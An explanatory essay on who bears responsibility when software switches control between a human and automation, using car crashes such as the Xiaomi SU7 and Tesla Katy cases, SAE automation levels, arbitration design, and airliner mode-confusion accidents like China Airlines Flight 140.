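# Who is responsible when software switches control between a person and a machine

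## What it means to switch control, and what "responsible" can mean

In many cars, aircraft and other machines, a person and an automatic system can both operate the controls, and software decides from moment to moment which of them does. When harm follows soon after a switch, the person may have had a duty to prevent it but no time to act, while the automation may have been able to prevent it but had no duty, because only people and organisations have duties. Engineers, accident investigators, courts and legislators have each developed ways of deciding who is responsible for such a switch, and they often reach different conclusions.

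A crash in Anhui province, eastern China, in March 2025 followed the typical pattern. Three college students died when a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway. Navigate On Autopilot, the car's assisted-driving feature, had been on for seventeen minutes. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) gives the sequence from vehicle data that Xiaomi gave to the police. At 22:44:24 the system detected obstacles, issued a warning and began to slow the car from 116 km/h. At 22:44:25 the driver took manual control, steering 22 degrees to the left and braking at 31%. Within the next three seconds the car hit the barrier at 97 km/h. A car at 116 km/h covers about 32 metres a second, so the car travelled roughly 60 to 120 metres between the warning and the impact.

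It is hard to say who was driving, because software had steered for seventeen minutes and a person steered for the last few seconds at most. Accounts of the switch also differ. Gulf News' *Fatal Xiaomi crash raises questions about assisted driving tech in China* carried Xiaomi's statement that the car issued a warning and "handed control to the driver". The OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that the driver took control from the system. The log is compatible with both accounts. The difference matters because only in the OECD's account did the driver choose to take over.

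An override is a human input that prevails over the automation, though some or all of the automation may stay on. "The software was on" and "the driver was driving" can therefore both be true. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary notice from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes an override that preceded a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 had Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged on a street with a 30 mph limit. The driver pressed the accelerator to 100%, which overrode the system, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed into a house and killed an occupant. The NTSB had not yet determined the cause when it published the notice.

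### The arbiter, and two ways of dividing control

The *arbiter* is the software, or the part of it, that determines whether the human's or the automation's commands take effect, or how the two are combined. It can be a single rule, such as switching off cruise control when the driver touches the brake, or a formula that blends two steering commands. Engineers wrote that rule or formula long before the trip, so even in the last second before a crash, the arbiter is applying a choice that people had already made.

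In *traded control*, control passes whole from one party to the other at a given instant. With cruise control, for example, the car holds its speed until the driver brakes, and from then on the driver alone controls the speed. In *shared control*, the human and the automation act on the same control at the same time. With lane-keeping assistance, a motor nudges the steering wheel towards the middle of the lane while the driver's hands are on it, and the car follows the combined effort. One car can use both at once, with traded control of speed and shared control of steering. Traded control is easier to investigate because control changes hands at a specific moment. If a car drifts off the road while a person and a motor are both turning the wheel, an investigator has to work out how much each contributed.

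It also matters who starts the switch. *From semi to fully autonomous vehicles* (Bellet, Cunneen and colleagues, 2019) contrasts anti-lock brakes with automatic emergency braking. With anti-lock brakes, the driver decides to brake and the machine improves the braking, which raises few liability problems. Emergency braking can begin when the driver has not seen the obstacle, so the machine both decides to brake and does the braking. Handing control back to a person is riskier still, because people need time to resume. Studies cited in the paper put the critical period at 5 to 25 seconds, depending on distraction and the situation on the road. The Xiaomi log shows two to four seconds between warning and impact.

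### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Human-factors engineers, who study how people and machines work together, distinguish four concepts that people lump together when they talk about "being in control". *Ability* is having the means and skill to perceive, choose and act, including resources such as time. *Authority* is what the designers or the rules allow a party to do, including changing who has control. Designers can give that authority to the human, the machine or both. *Control* is actually steering events, by repeatedly perceiving, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Responsibility* is both a duty assigned beforehand and the account someone has to give afterwards.

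These should stand in a fixed order. If each is a share of the driving task, then for any one party:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be held responsible for more of the task than they had the right to control, or be given the right to control more than they can handle. The most extreme violation is to have a machine do all the driving while the human keeps all the responsibility.

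At 22:44:25 the Xiaomi driver had full authority over the car and full responsibility for it, but the driver's ability was limited to what a person can do in the last few seconds at expressway speed. Judged at that instant, the arrangement fails the test. A manufacturer could reply that we should judge the whole seventeen minutes, because the driver had been free to watch the road, brake or switch the system off, and the duty covered all of that time. I think this reply has some force, but it assumes that a person who is not steering can keep watching as well as one who is, and we need experiments to find out whether that is true.

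Designers sometimes break the order on purpose. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, the car could take over in an emergency if the driver had too little time to react, but the driver kept the authority to take control back. The engineers accepted this mismatch because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the machine.

### The SAE levels

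Carmakers and regulators usually describe how a person and a system divide the driving with J3016, a six-level scale from the engineering standards body SAE International. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the scale, sorts driving features by the roles of the human and the system while the feature is on.

| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
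|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Human user, when the system asks |
| 4, high | System | System | System |
| 5, full | System | System | System |

The fallback is the person or system that must take over the driving or bring the car to a safe stop when the automated system fails or reaches its limits. Those limits make up the *operational design domain*, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed the feature for. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in having no such limits, so a Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled person could.

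At Level 3, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks the user to take over. A Level 2 driver must take over immediately whenever the need arises, so handing back control one second before impact is consistent with the Level 2 role, even if it is useless to the driver. The levels also differ in who ensures that the feature is used only within its operational design domain. Makers design Level 3 and 4 features to detect the edge of their domain and not to operate beyond it, whereas at Levels 1 and 2 the driver judges when the feature is appropriate. One of SAE International's sample domains is a freeway with slow traffic, fair weather, good lane markings and no construction. A Level 2 feature designed for that domain may keep operating when the car reaches roadworks, so the driver has to notice them.

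None of this settles who is liable. SAE International writes that the roles relate to "technical aspects of vehicle operation rather than to legal aspects", and warns that "driver" may have a different meaning in law. It discourages loose use of "control" for the same reason. The roles also do not depend on behaviour, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intended the feature to do, because no set of tests can establish the level conclusively. If courts based liability directly on the level, manufacturers would in effect be setting the rule courts use to judge them.

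The Eno Center for Transportation (2017), an American think tank, linked the levels of automation to a "corresponding assignment of liability". It took the driver to be clearly responsible at Level 1 and free of any duty to intervene at Levels 4 and 5, and called control a "hot potato" at the levels in between. This moves too quickly from levels to liability. Even the NTSB, in its notice on the Katy crash, attributes to SAE International the view that a Level 2 driver must be "fully responsible for driving the vehicle". SAE's definition includes only the expectation that the driver completes the task of watching and supervises the system.

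The April 2021 edition is still current. SAE International's catalogue dates the latest revision to 30 April 2021, and the NTSB cited that edition in July 2026. A revision is planned. The catalogue entry for the technically equivalent international document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), gives its status as "to be revised", a stage listed as starting in June 2023 and completed in October 2025.

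Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, want a new edition of the levels to describe what the system can do, and where, separately from what the human has to do. At present one number covers both. They also criticise the levels for neglecting shared control. Their own paper illustrates the confusion, because it classes lane-keeping assistance as Level 1, while SAE International leaves it out of the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. Their new evidence is slight, consisting of a three-hour workshop with seven experts based in Europe, but anyone can check the complaint about the single number against the definitions.

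### Five senses of "responsible" in one crash

"Responsible" has at least five senses, and in the Xiaomi crash they point to different parties.

*Causal responsibility* is the extent to which someone's choices made a difference to the outcome. The engineers whose system reacted so late may bear some of it. The driver may too, more for the seventeen minutes before the warning than for the seconds after it, as may the people who arranged the roadworks, which had narrowed the traffic into an adjusted lane. Someone can be causally responsible for a harm without being at fault.

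*Role responsibility* consists of the duties attached to a position. The driver of a Level 2 car has to supervise throughout, and that duty applied at 22:44:25 whatever the chance of success. Makers have duties too. The OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025), another machine-written entry, reports that Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s in September 2025 because their Level 2 highway assistant might not recognise or respond adequately to extreme scenarios. Xiaomi had a duty to repair that weakness whether or not the weakness had played any part in the March crash.

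*Moral blame* is the judgment that someone acted badly and could have done otherwise. A driver with a second or two to respond is a poor target for it, at least for those seconds. The journalist 刘 (2026), in *临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, uses a Chinese phrase that blames the system instead, applying 临危甩锅 (roughly "dumping the blame at the moment of danger") to assisted-driving systems that quit a second before impact.

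The two legal senses are harder to illustrate from this crash because Malay Mail (2025) reported a police investigation, but the news accounts include no verdict. The examples here come instead from rules that China's Supreme People's Court issued in 2026. *Criminal liability* exposes a person to punishment. In February 2026 the court published a guiding case on dangerous driving, under which a driver who switches on assistance is still the one driving and must do so safely. *Civil liability* is a duty to compensate. In opinions of 7 September 2026 the court directed judges to uphold claims against the driver together with the maker or seller when the driver's fault and a defect in the car together caused the damage.

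A court could therefore convict a driver and order the manufacturer to help pay the victims on the same facts. But the claimant still has to persuade a court that the car was defective, and the rules as 刘 reports them don't make a late hand-back a defect in itself, so 刘's headline seems premature in declaring the blame-dumping over.

### Who may have to answer

An arbiter cannot pay damages or serve a sentence, so a person or an organisation has to be responsible for what it did. The human at the controls is usually the first candidate, because their duty is explicit and they are easy to identify. The vehicle maker is another, because it chose the arbiter, set the conditions for its use and wrote the instructions. If the maker bought the system from a supplier, the supplier may know more than the maker about why control switched. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car-industry research centre at North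 China University of Technology, expects responsibility to spread from the driver to carmakers and system suppliers as Level 3 and Level 4 cars come into use.

The company that operates the vehicle or employs the person may also be responsible when the vehicle belongs to a fleet or the person is at work. For driverless fleets, SAE International defines a dispatching entity, which checks that each vehicle is ready before switching its system on. An airline or haulage firm makes similar choices about training, schedules and equipment, and a tired or badly trained pilot or driver may have had little say in them.

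The regulator is responsible in a weaker sense, for allowing a design onto the road or for setting the duties badly. Chinese regulators moved to tighten the rules for driver assistance after the Xiaomi crash, and a mandatory national standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. The standard defines combined driver assistance as a system that helps a driver who is continuously observing the traffic and controlling the vehicle. This definition depends on the driver's attention, which may have lapsed by the time the warning sounds.

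## How the arbiter decides who acts

An arbiter works in a rapid cycle. It reads its inputs, applies a rule, sends a command to the steering or brakes, and lets the person know who has control. *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, by Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, describes this full cycle for one arbiter in a simulated car. The car has three modes, named after ways of holding a horse's reins. In Tight Rein, the driver steers and the automation helps. In Loose Rein, the automation does most of the steering and the driver chooses the manoeuvres. In Secured Rein, the automation drives and the driver can let go.

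The arbiter uses information about the driver, the automation and the road. Touch sensors detect whether the driver is holding the control stick, and force sensors in the stick measure how tightly. The system also estimates whether the driver is distracted or drowsy, as some production cars do with cameras. It checks whether the automation can still handle the situation and whether the road still meets the conditions for the current mode. Secured Rein, for instance, works only on specially certified roads, where the driver should not meet unexpected roadworks.

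The rule is a *state machine*, a list of modes and the events that switch the car between them. A tighter grip moves the car towards manual driving, and a looser grip moves it towards automation. Except in emergencies, the automation can only start changes that reduce automation. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. The rule also blocks some requests. For example, if the driver presses the button for Tight Rein with both hands off the stick, the system gives a warning and does not hand over control.

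The arbiter divides the steering between the driver and the automation. In the assisted mode, the automation might supply 30% of the steering angle and the driver the rest. When the driver loosens their grip, arrows on a screen point to the new mode, and the stick vibrates faster and faster until the change is complete. If a handover requires the driver to hold the stick and they aren't holding it, the system uses a sound and a visual message instead, because the driver wouldn't feel the vibration. Twenty people tried the car in a simulator and rated their awareness of the mode at 5.35 out of 7 on average. This is weak evidence that the signals work, since a driver who is wrong about the mode usually doesn't know it.

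### Blending and switching

Engineers often write the arbiter's output as a weighted average:

u = αh + (1 − α)a

Here h is the human's command, a is the machine's command, and u is the command that the vehicle carries out. The weight α ranges from 0, where the automation has full control, to 1, where the human does. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) also puts the weight on the human, but *Shared Control Strategies for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano Sandoval, 2022) puts it on the automation, so a high weight means more human control in the first paper and more automation control in the second.

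Traded control is the case in which α can only be 0 or 1, so *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending.

Suppose a driver steers 10° left, the automation commands 4° left, and α is 0.7. The wheels turn by 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2°. Under traded control they would turn by either 10° or 4°.

Suppose a stalled car blocks the middle of the road, and steering at least 4° to either side will clear it. The driver steers 6° to the left (+6) and the automation steers 6° to the right (−6). Either command is safe by itself. With α at 0.5, the blend is 0° and the vehicle hits the stalled car. With α at 0.7, the blend is 2.4° to the left, which still causes a collision. The blend is 12α − 6, so the vehicle gets past only if α is above about 0.83 or below about 0.17. The other two thirds of the possible weights lead to a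 crash. Traded control avoids this crash as long as the arbiter picks one party and stays with it.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argues that averaging two safe paths can give an unsafe one. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports collisions from such averaging in simulation, even with a nearly ideal human operator. Trautman attributes the problem to the automation choosing a single best path before the averaging starts, so it never looks for a safe path close to the one the human wants. He proposes choosing the path in one step, weighing safety, efficiency and agreement with the human together. Linear blending is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which keeps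 the blend and adds a safety step after it.

Designers can fix the weight α or let it vary. Wang and colleagues describe a rule that gives control to the human when their behaviour is safe, to the automation when that behaviour is dangerous, and to a preset mix of the two in between. Other rules calculate the weight from the driver's state, the time left before a collision or before the car leaves its lane, or the degree of conflict between the two commands. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) treats the weight as a measure of confidence, with a low value for a person who cannot be trusted to make the right decisions. A designer who uses that rule must define in advance when a driver cannot be trusted.

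### Thresholds, delay and hysteresis

Traded control needs a threshold, such as an amount of force at which control switches. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) gives exact values for a simulated car at Delft University of Technology. If the driver turned the wheel with more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, the automation's authority fell to zero. At the rim of a wheel 38 cm across, this is a force of about one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. The automation regained authority gradually, and only after the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second.

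The delay prevents what Kelsch (2012), in *Arbitration between Driver and Automation*, calls switch chatter. Without it, a force hovering around 0.2 newton metres would flip control back and forth. Another remedy is *hysteresis*, which uses one threshold for switching and a different one for switching back. For example, if the driver gains control above 3 newton metres and loses it only below 1, a force wavering between 1.5 and 2.5 does not switch control. Baltzer and colleagues used hysteresis for the grip on their control stick.

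Both remedies have drawbacks. At 50 km/h, the speed in the Delft study, a car travels 14 metres during a one-second delay. With hysteresis, the same force on the wheel can occur in either mode, so drivers cannot tell from how hard they steer whether they or the machine has control.

Timing a warning or an automatic intervention involves a similar trade-off. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) explains that an early warning leaves time to respond but brings false alarms, which can lead people to distrust the system or switch it off. A late warning reduces false alarms but may leave too little time to respond. Automatic emergency braking is an extreme case because it may not act until about 0.8 seconds before a collision.

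Kelsch, an engineer at the German Aerospace Center, reported simulator tests of automatic swerving in which a motor turned the steering wheel with 4.5 to 9.9 newton metres of torque. The tests did not establish a good moment to start the intervention or a balance between letting the driver override the motor and letting the swerve succeed.

### Haptic shared control in the simulator

In *haptic shared control*, the driver and a motor both push on the same steering wheel, and the driver feels the motor's push through their hands. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compares this to two people moving a piece of furniture. Drivers take control by tightening their grip and stiffening their arms, and yield it by relaxing. The software doesn't need to calculate an α, because the balance depends on how stiffly each side holds the wheel. In a car with a mechanical link between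 the steering wheel and the tyres, a driver who pushes harder than the motor has final authority over the steering. Marcano Sandoval notes that in a steer-by-wire car, which has no such link, the automation has final authority.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested three ways of combining a driver with an automatic system. Under Autopilot, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button. Under Active Safety, the driver steered until the automation took over to avoid an obstacle. Under haptic shared control, both steered throughout. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at a constant 10 metres a second past ten obstacles per run. Each obstacle became visible 40 metres ahead, which left four seconds to avoid it. In every run the researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and two others from the automation. The table gives the number of obstacles hit.

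| Scheme | Both could detect it | Only the automation could | Only the driver could | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 0 of 66 (0%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |

When driving alone, the humans and the automation each hit every obstacle hidden from them, which was 20% of the total, and no others. Every combination of the two did better overall than either alone. But the combinations also produced nine collisions with obstacles that both parties could detect, an error neither made alone.

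Haptic shared control had the fewest hits, but the choice of scheme was not a statistically significant predictor of hits overall. The clear difference was the 28.8% under Active Safety, where drivers often would not let go of the wheel when the automation tried to steer around an obstacle they could not see. Under Autopilot, the vehicle moved aside later when only the driver could see the obstacle. It was on average 8.3 metres from the obstacle by the time it had moved a metre off the centreline, compared with 11 metres under Active Safety.

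The participants also knew that faults were coming, and one obstacle in five was invisible to the automation. On a real road, a driver may go for months without a fault and stop looking for one. That inattention would probably hurt Autopilot most, because under that scheme the driver has nothing to do until something goes wrong.

*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibration cues for drivers, cites a 2011 simulator experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid each obstacle. They hit 15.2% of obstacles with haptic shared control and 21.2% when steering alone. De Winter and colleagues discuss a 2008 simulator test in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. All the drivers using traded control left the road, while those using haptic shared control stayed in their lane.

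A second study from 2020, also led by Bhardwaj, supports traded control in emergencies. The automation swerved to avoid a pedestrian, and in the traded version it disconnected the steering wheel during the swerve. De Winter and colleagues used the results to estimate collisions per 1,000 emergencies, assuming that the automation works in 99% of them and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. They estimated 10 collisions with traded control, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. These figures depend on the assumed reliability and on an automatic swerve that always succeeded when it worked as intended. The driver should not be responsible for the steering while the steering wheel is disconnected.

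### The debate between shared and traded control

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink staged this debate in their lectures for ten years before they published it, with each of them taking a part. De Winter begins with six pitfalls of automation:

- People lose track of the traffic or of the mode the automation is in.
- They lose skills that they no longer practise.
- Their workload swings between boredom and overload.
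- They adapt their behaviour in ways that use up the safety benefit, for example by driving faster.
- They rely on the automation when they should not (misuse).
- They leave it off when it would help (disuse).

Abbink argues that these problems come from traded control rather than from automation itself. A driver who only supervises gets little information until something goes wrong, and then has to understand the situation and act at once. With haptic shared control, the driver always feels what the automation is about to do, can correct it without switching it off, and keeps practising. Traded control works in aviation, he says, because airlines select and train pilots, procedures are strict, and there is usually more time, advantages that drivers lack.

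He thinks traded control is best once carmakers accept responsibility while the automation is active, but that drivers should share control as long as they have to answer for its failures. Sharing control follows the principle that responsibility should not exceed ability, because it keeps the driver's hands and attention on the task they will answer for.

De Winter replies that keeping the driver involved also keeps the driver's errors. He cites a simulator study in which haptic shared control reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 cm, a small gain on a task that machines already do better than people. The same drivers went faster with the guidance, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, so shared control has the problem of behavioural adaptation too. It can also cause mode confusion, because the motor's push is sometimes too weak to feel. And if the driver wants to change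 lanes while the automation is steering to stay in lane, they will push the wheel in opposite directions.

Abbink and De Winter also disagree about emergency braking, the best evidence for traded control. Abbink leaves it out of the comparison because it acts only at the last moment, when a person couldn't react in time. De Winter accuses him of protecting his argument by excluding the counterexample. Abbink has a point, since nobody relies on emergency braking for ordinary driving and it gives drivers little reason to stop paying attention. But an arbiter that brakes when the driver doesn't is still trading control, and any general rule against traded control would have to allow for it.

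Petermeijer, who mediates, thinks the choice between trading and sharing control depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road the automation can ask for help well in advance, so traded control works. In a city nobody knows beforehand how much warning it can give, so he thinks the driver should share control or at least keep their hands near the wheel. He also finds gaps on both sides. He says there is little evidence that a driver with hands on the wheel stays attentive. He also considers De Winter's argument from the large share of accidents due to human error unfair, because the law already makes drivers responsible for controlling their cars.

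Petermeijer's view fits the experiments best, although the performance curves he uses to illustrate it are hypothetical. The spread of driverless taxis since 2022 supports De Winter's confidence in the technology, but it provides little evidence about how to hand control to a driver, because these taxis don't have one.

In a test-track study by Petermeijer and others, the same software guided a car too close to a parked one, and drivers preferred to correct it through shared control rather than switch it off. The Delft simulator study suggests why such corrections can still be unpleasant. Its 24 drivers felt less understood by the car when their steering conflicted more with the automation's. George and colleagues treat this finding as preliminary because the drivers all came from one university community.

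### How an arbiter fails

An arbiter can fail in five main ways, each at a different point in the cycle.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It switches too late | The threshold leaves less time than the person needs | The Xiaomi SU7 warned its driver two to four seconds before impact |
| It switches without notice | Control changes but no signal reaches the person | The automation in the 2008 simulator test failed silently just before a curve |
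| It switches to someone unable to act | The inputs miss that the person is asleep, distracted or not holding the controls | A touch sensor detects a hand on the wheel but not whether the driver is watching the road |
| It refuses a valid human command | The human's weight is too low or the motor is too strong | Strong haptic guidance can be too hard to override when the automation steers towards oncoming traffic |
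| It accepts a mistaken human command | The human prevails although the automation has better information | Drivers under Active Safety held the wheel and hit 19 of the 66 obstacles hidden from them |

The last two failures trade off against each other. If a designer makes the automation easier to override, it will refuse fewer valid commands but accept more mistaken ones. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but with any given sensors the designer has to choose between them. Blending doesn't remove this tradeoff. In the stalled car example, the arbiter partly refused two valid commands at once.

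One crash can involve several of these failures. A late warning is worse for a distracted driver, and a driver who gets no signal may give a command for the wrong mode, as pilots have done. Separating the failures still helps investigators, because each involves a different part of the design.

### Who made the choice

For any given input, the arbiter's settings determine who gets control. In the Delft simulator, a driver who pushed with 0.3 newton metres took over from the automation. If the researchers had set the threshold at 0.5 before the drive, the same push would have left the automation steering. The same applies to the length of a delay, the strength of a motor and the timing of a warning. In this sense, each switch results from a designer's earlier choice, even if the designer never imagined that particular road or driver.

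Some evidence supports the objection that no designer can foresee every case. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) describes a simulated robot that had learned a path around an obstacle. The researchers then moved the obstacle by different amounts in two tests. The highest weight on the robot's command that still avoided a collision was 0.1 in one test and 0.6 in the other. No single fixed weight would have suited both, since 0.6 would have caused a crash in the first test and 0.1 would have wasted most of the robot's help in the second. In the Michigan experiment, the nine collisions with obstacles that both parties could detect are even harder to predict from the design, because they arose from how the two interacted.

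Designers can use a weight that adapts to the situation, but they still choose how it adapts and what the arbiter does in unfamiliar conditions. Baltzer and colleagues limited full automation to certified roads and specified a minimal risk manoeuvre for when a driver does not respond. They could make both decisions without foreseeing a particular emergency. A manufacturer can likewise test for the errors that appear when people and automation work together, and decide whether the error rate is low enough to sell the car.

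The objection therefore limits designers' responsibility but does not remove it. Although it is unreasonable to blame them for failing to predict one unusual crash, they can reasonably be asked why they chose a particular threshold, what they knew about the errors on either side of it, and why they allowed the arbiter to operate where they had not tested it. Those questions concern the designers' causal and role responsibility, and the answers do not settle moral blame or legal liability.

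The arbiter's rules do not excuse the driver. A force threshold has no effect until somebody turns the wheel, and pushing the accelerator to the floor is also a choice. But the driver makes these choices during the trip, under rules that other people wrote and that the driver may never have seen.

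## Mode changes in the cockpit that crews missed or could not overrule

Airline pilots study the rules of their automation more closely than most drivers do, and they practise with it in simulators before they carry passengers. Even so, some crews have lost track of what it was doing, and others have understood it but been unable to stop it. Investigators have reconstructed many of these flights second by second, and courts have ruled on several.

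### How an autopilot changes mode

An airliner has several automatic systems that can work separately. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle sets the engines' thrust. The flight director calculates the pitch and bank needed to follow a chosen path and shows them as bars on a screen, which a pilot can follow by hand with the autopilot off. Each system has modes. One autopilot mode holds an altitude, another descends at a chosen rate, and go-around mode climbs away from the runway when the crew abandons a landing.

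Pilots change modes by pressing buttons, but the automation also changes modes by itself. It may do so because it has reached a target, as when a climbing aircraft nears the selected altitude and levels off, or because a protection has acted to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give the example of the Boeing 737-300, which drops its vertical-speed mode if the climb or descent is so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range. The rate of climb can then change sharply although neither pilot has touched anything.

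An automatic protection can act when a limit is exceeded by a very small margin. In September 1994 the captain of an Airbus A310 approaching Paris Orly was flying by hand with the autothrottle on. The crew selected the next flap setting at 197 knots, two knots above its limit. According to the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents, the French accident investigator, this triggered a change to a mode that climbs or descends to a selected altitude, in this case 4,000 feet. Engine power increased, and the crew resisted the increase without identifying its cause. The nose rose to 59 degrees and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew regained control at about 800 feet.

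One input can also have different effects at different moments. On the Airbus A320, a mode called open descent sets the engines to idle and controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Sarter and Woods list three ways to enter it. A pilot can select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, or pull the speed knob while a certain other mode is on. If the aircraft is already close to its previous target altitude, selecting a lower one is enough. An A320 entered open descent on its approach to Bangalore in February 1990, and the crew discovered this only ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover. The crash killed 92 people.

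The crew can read the current modes on the *flight mode annunciator*, a group of abbreviations on the main flight display. When a mode changes, new letters appear, and many aircraft outline them with a box for a few seconds. A pilot who is looking at the runway, the airspeed or the other pilot can easily miss the change.

### Mode confusion and automation surprise

*Mode confusion* occurs when a pilot believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another. An *automation surprise* is any behaviour of the automation that the pilot did not expect, even if the pilot knows which mode it is in. Sarter and Woods used a survey and a simulator study to investigate both.

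A survey of 737-300 pilots at one airline drew 135 replies from 887 questionnaires. The pilots described 28 surprises from mode changes that they had not commanded and 38 from the way the software calculated a descent path. These counts don't measure how often surprises occur, since only 15% of the pilots replied and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so. The problem was not limited to beginners, as respondents averaged 944 hours on the aircraft.

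In the simulator, 20 pilots flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers introduced problems. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. Most of the 20 managed routine tasks well but had trouble with rare events that needed a fast response.

Before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots how they would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect it, or the levers will advance again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection. Of the four who included it, one did so only because he thought it was standard procedure. Some of the 16 could correctly describe the autothrottle's modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it, a problem the researchers call inert knowledge.

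Later the researchers asked the pilots how they would leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control ordered a sudden turn. Only three could name all three ways, and seven knew none. In another test the researchers removed the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the right instrument, because the main sign was that some symbols had disappeared.

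Sarter and Woods blame gaps in pilots' understanding of the automation and displays that do not show clearly enough what it is doing. Each problem makes the other worse, and with such displays, experience does little to fill the gaps. Much of their criticism is aimed at designers, who kept adding modes without providing for the extra knowledge and attention that pilots would need. One weakness of the simulator study is that each pilot worked alone, with an instructor in the other seat. A real second pilot might have caught some of the errors.

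For *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% across the events. If carelessness were the main cause of pilots' difficulty, the share would probably vary less.

### Interflug and China Airlines: pushing against the autopilot

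Two surfaces on an airliner's tail raise and lower the nose. The elevators move when the pilot pushes or pulls the control column. They are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface that moves slowly to keep the aircraft balanced, an adjustment called trim. On the Airbus A300 and A310, the pilot and autopilot could accidentally share control, with the pilot moving the elevators one way while the autopilot moved the stabiliser the other way.

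On 11 February 1991, an Interflug A310 with 109 people on board was approaching Moscow when a controller told the crew to go around. The autopilot began the climb. About 40 seconds later the captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the column forward, and the autopilot responded by trimming the stabiliser nose-up. Beyond a certain altitude the force on the column disconnected the autopilot, and the crew did not notice. They now had full manual control, with the stabiliser set to pitch up and the engines at high power.

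The aircraft climbed steeply and, depending on the account, stalled three or four times over more than six minutes. The crew recovered by reducing power, and nobody was hurt. German investigators found no technical fault and attributed the upset to a breakdown in interaction between the crew and the automation.

China Airlines Flight 140, an A300-600R, had much less height to spare at Nagoya on 26 April 1994. The first officer was flying by hand at about 1,070 feet when he accidentally touched the lever that starts a go-around. The table is based on the official Japanese account, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996).

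| Seconds after he touched the lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust increases and the flight director changes to go-around mode |
| 5 | The captain tells him that he has triggered the lever |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which start in go-around mode |
| 15 to 32 | The stabiliser moves from 5.3° to 12.3° nose-up while the first officer pushes the column |
| 25 and 40 | The captain points out that the aircraft is in go-around mode |
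| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots |
| 46 | He says that he still cannot push the nose down |
| 52 | A protection against stalling raises thrust to the maximum, which pitches the nose up further |
| 58 | The captain takes over |
| 80 | The stall warning sounds |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. The annunciator showed the correct mode and the captain mentioned it twice, so this was not a simple case of mode confusion. The crew could not cancel the go-around just by pressing the button for landing mode, because they first had to select other modes for both direction and height. They also had no alert for the position of the stabiliser. This aircraft makes a sound when a pilot trims by hand, but the autopilot trims silently. The first officer apparently pressed his trim switch three times with no effect, because the autopilot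 disabled it.

He could have disconnected the autopilots at any point in the 31 seconds before he did. After the first half of that time, disconnecting them would no longer have solved the problem, because the stabiliser would have stayed where the autopilot had left it.

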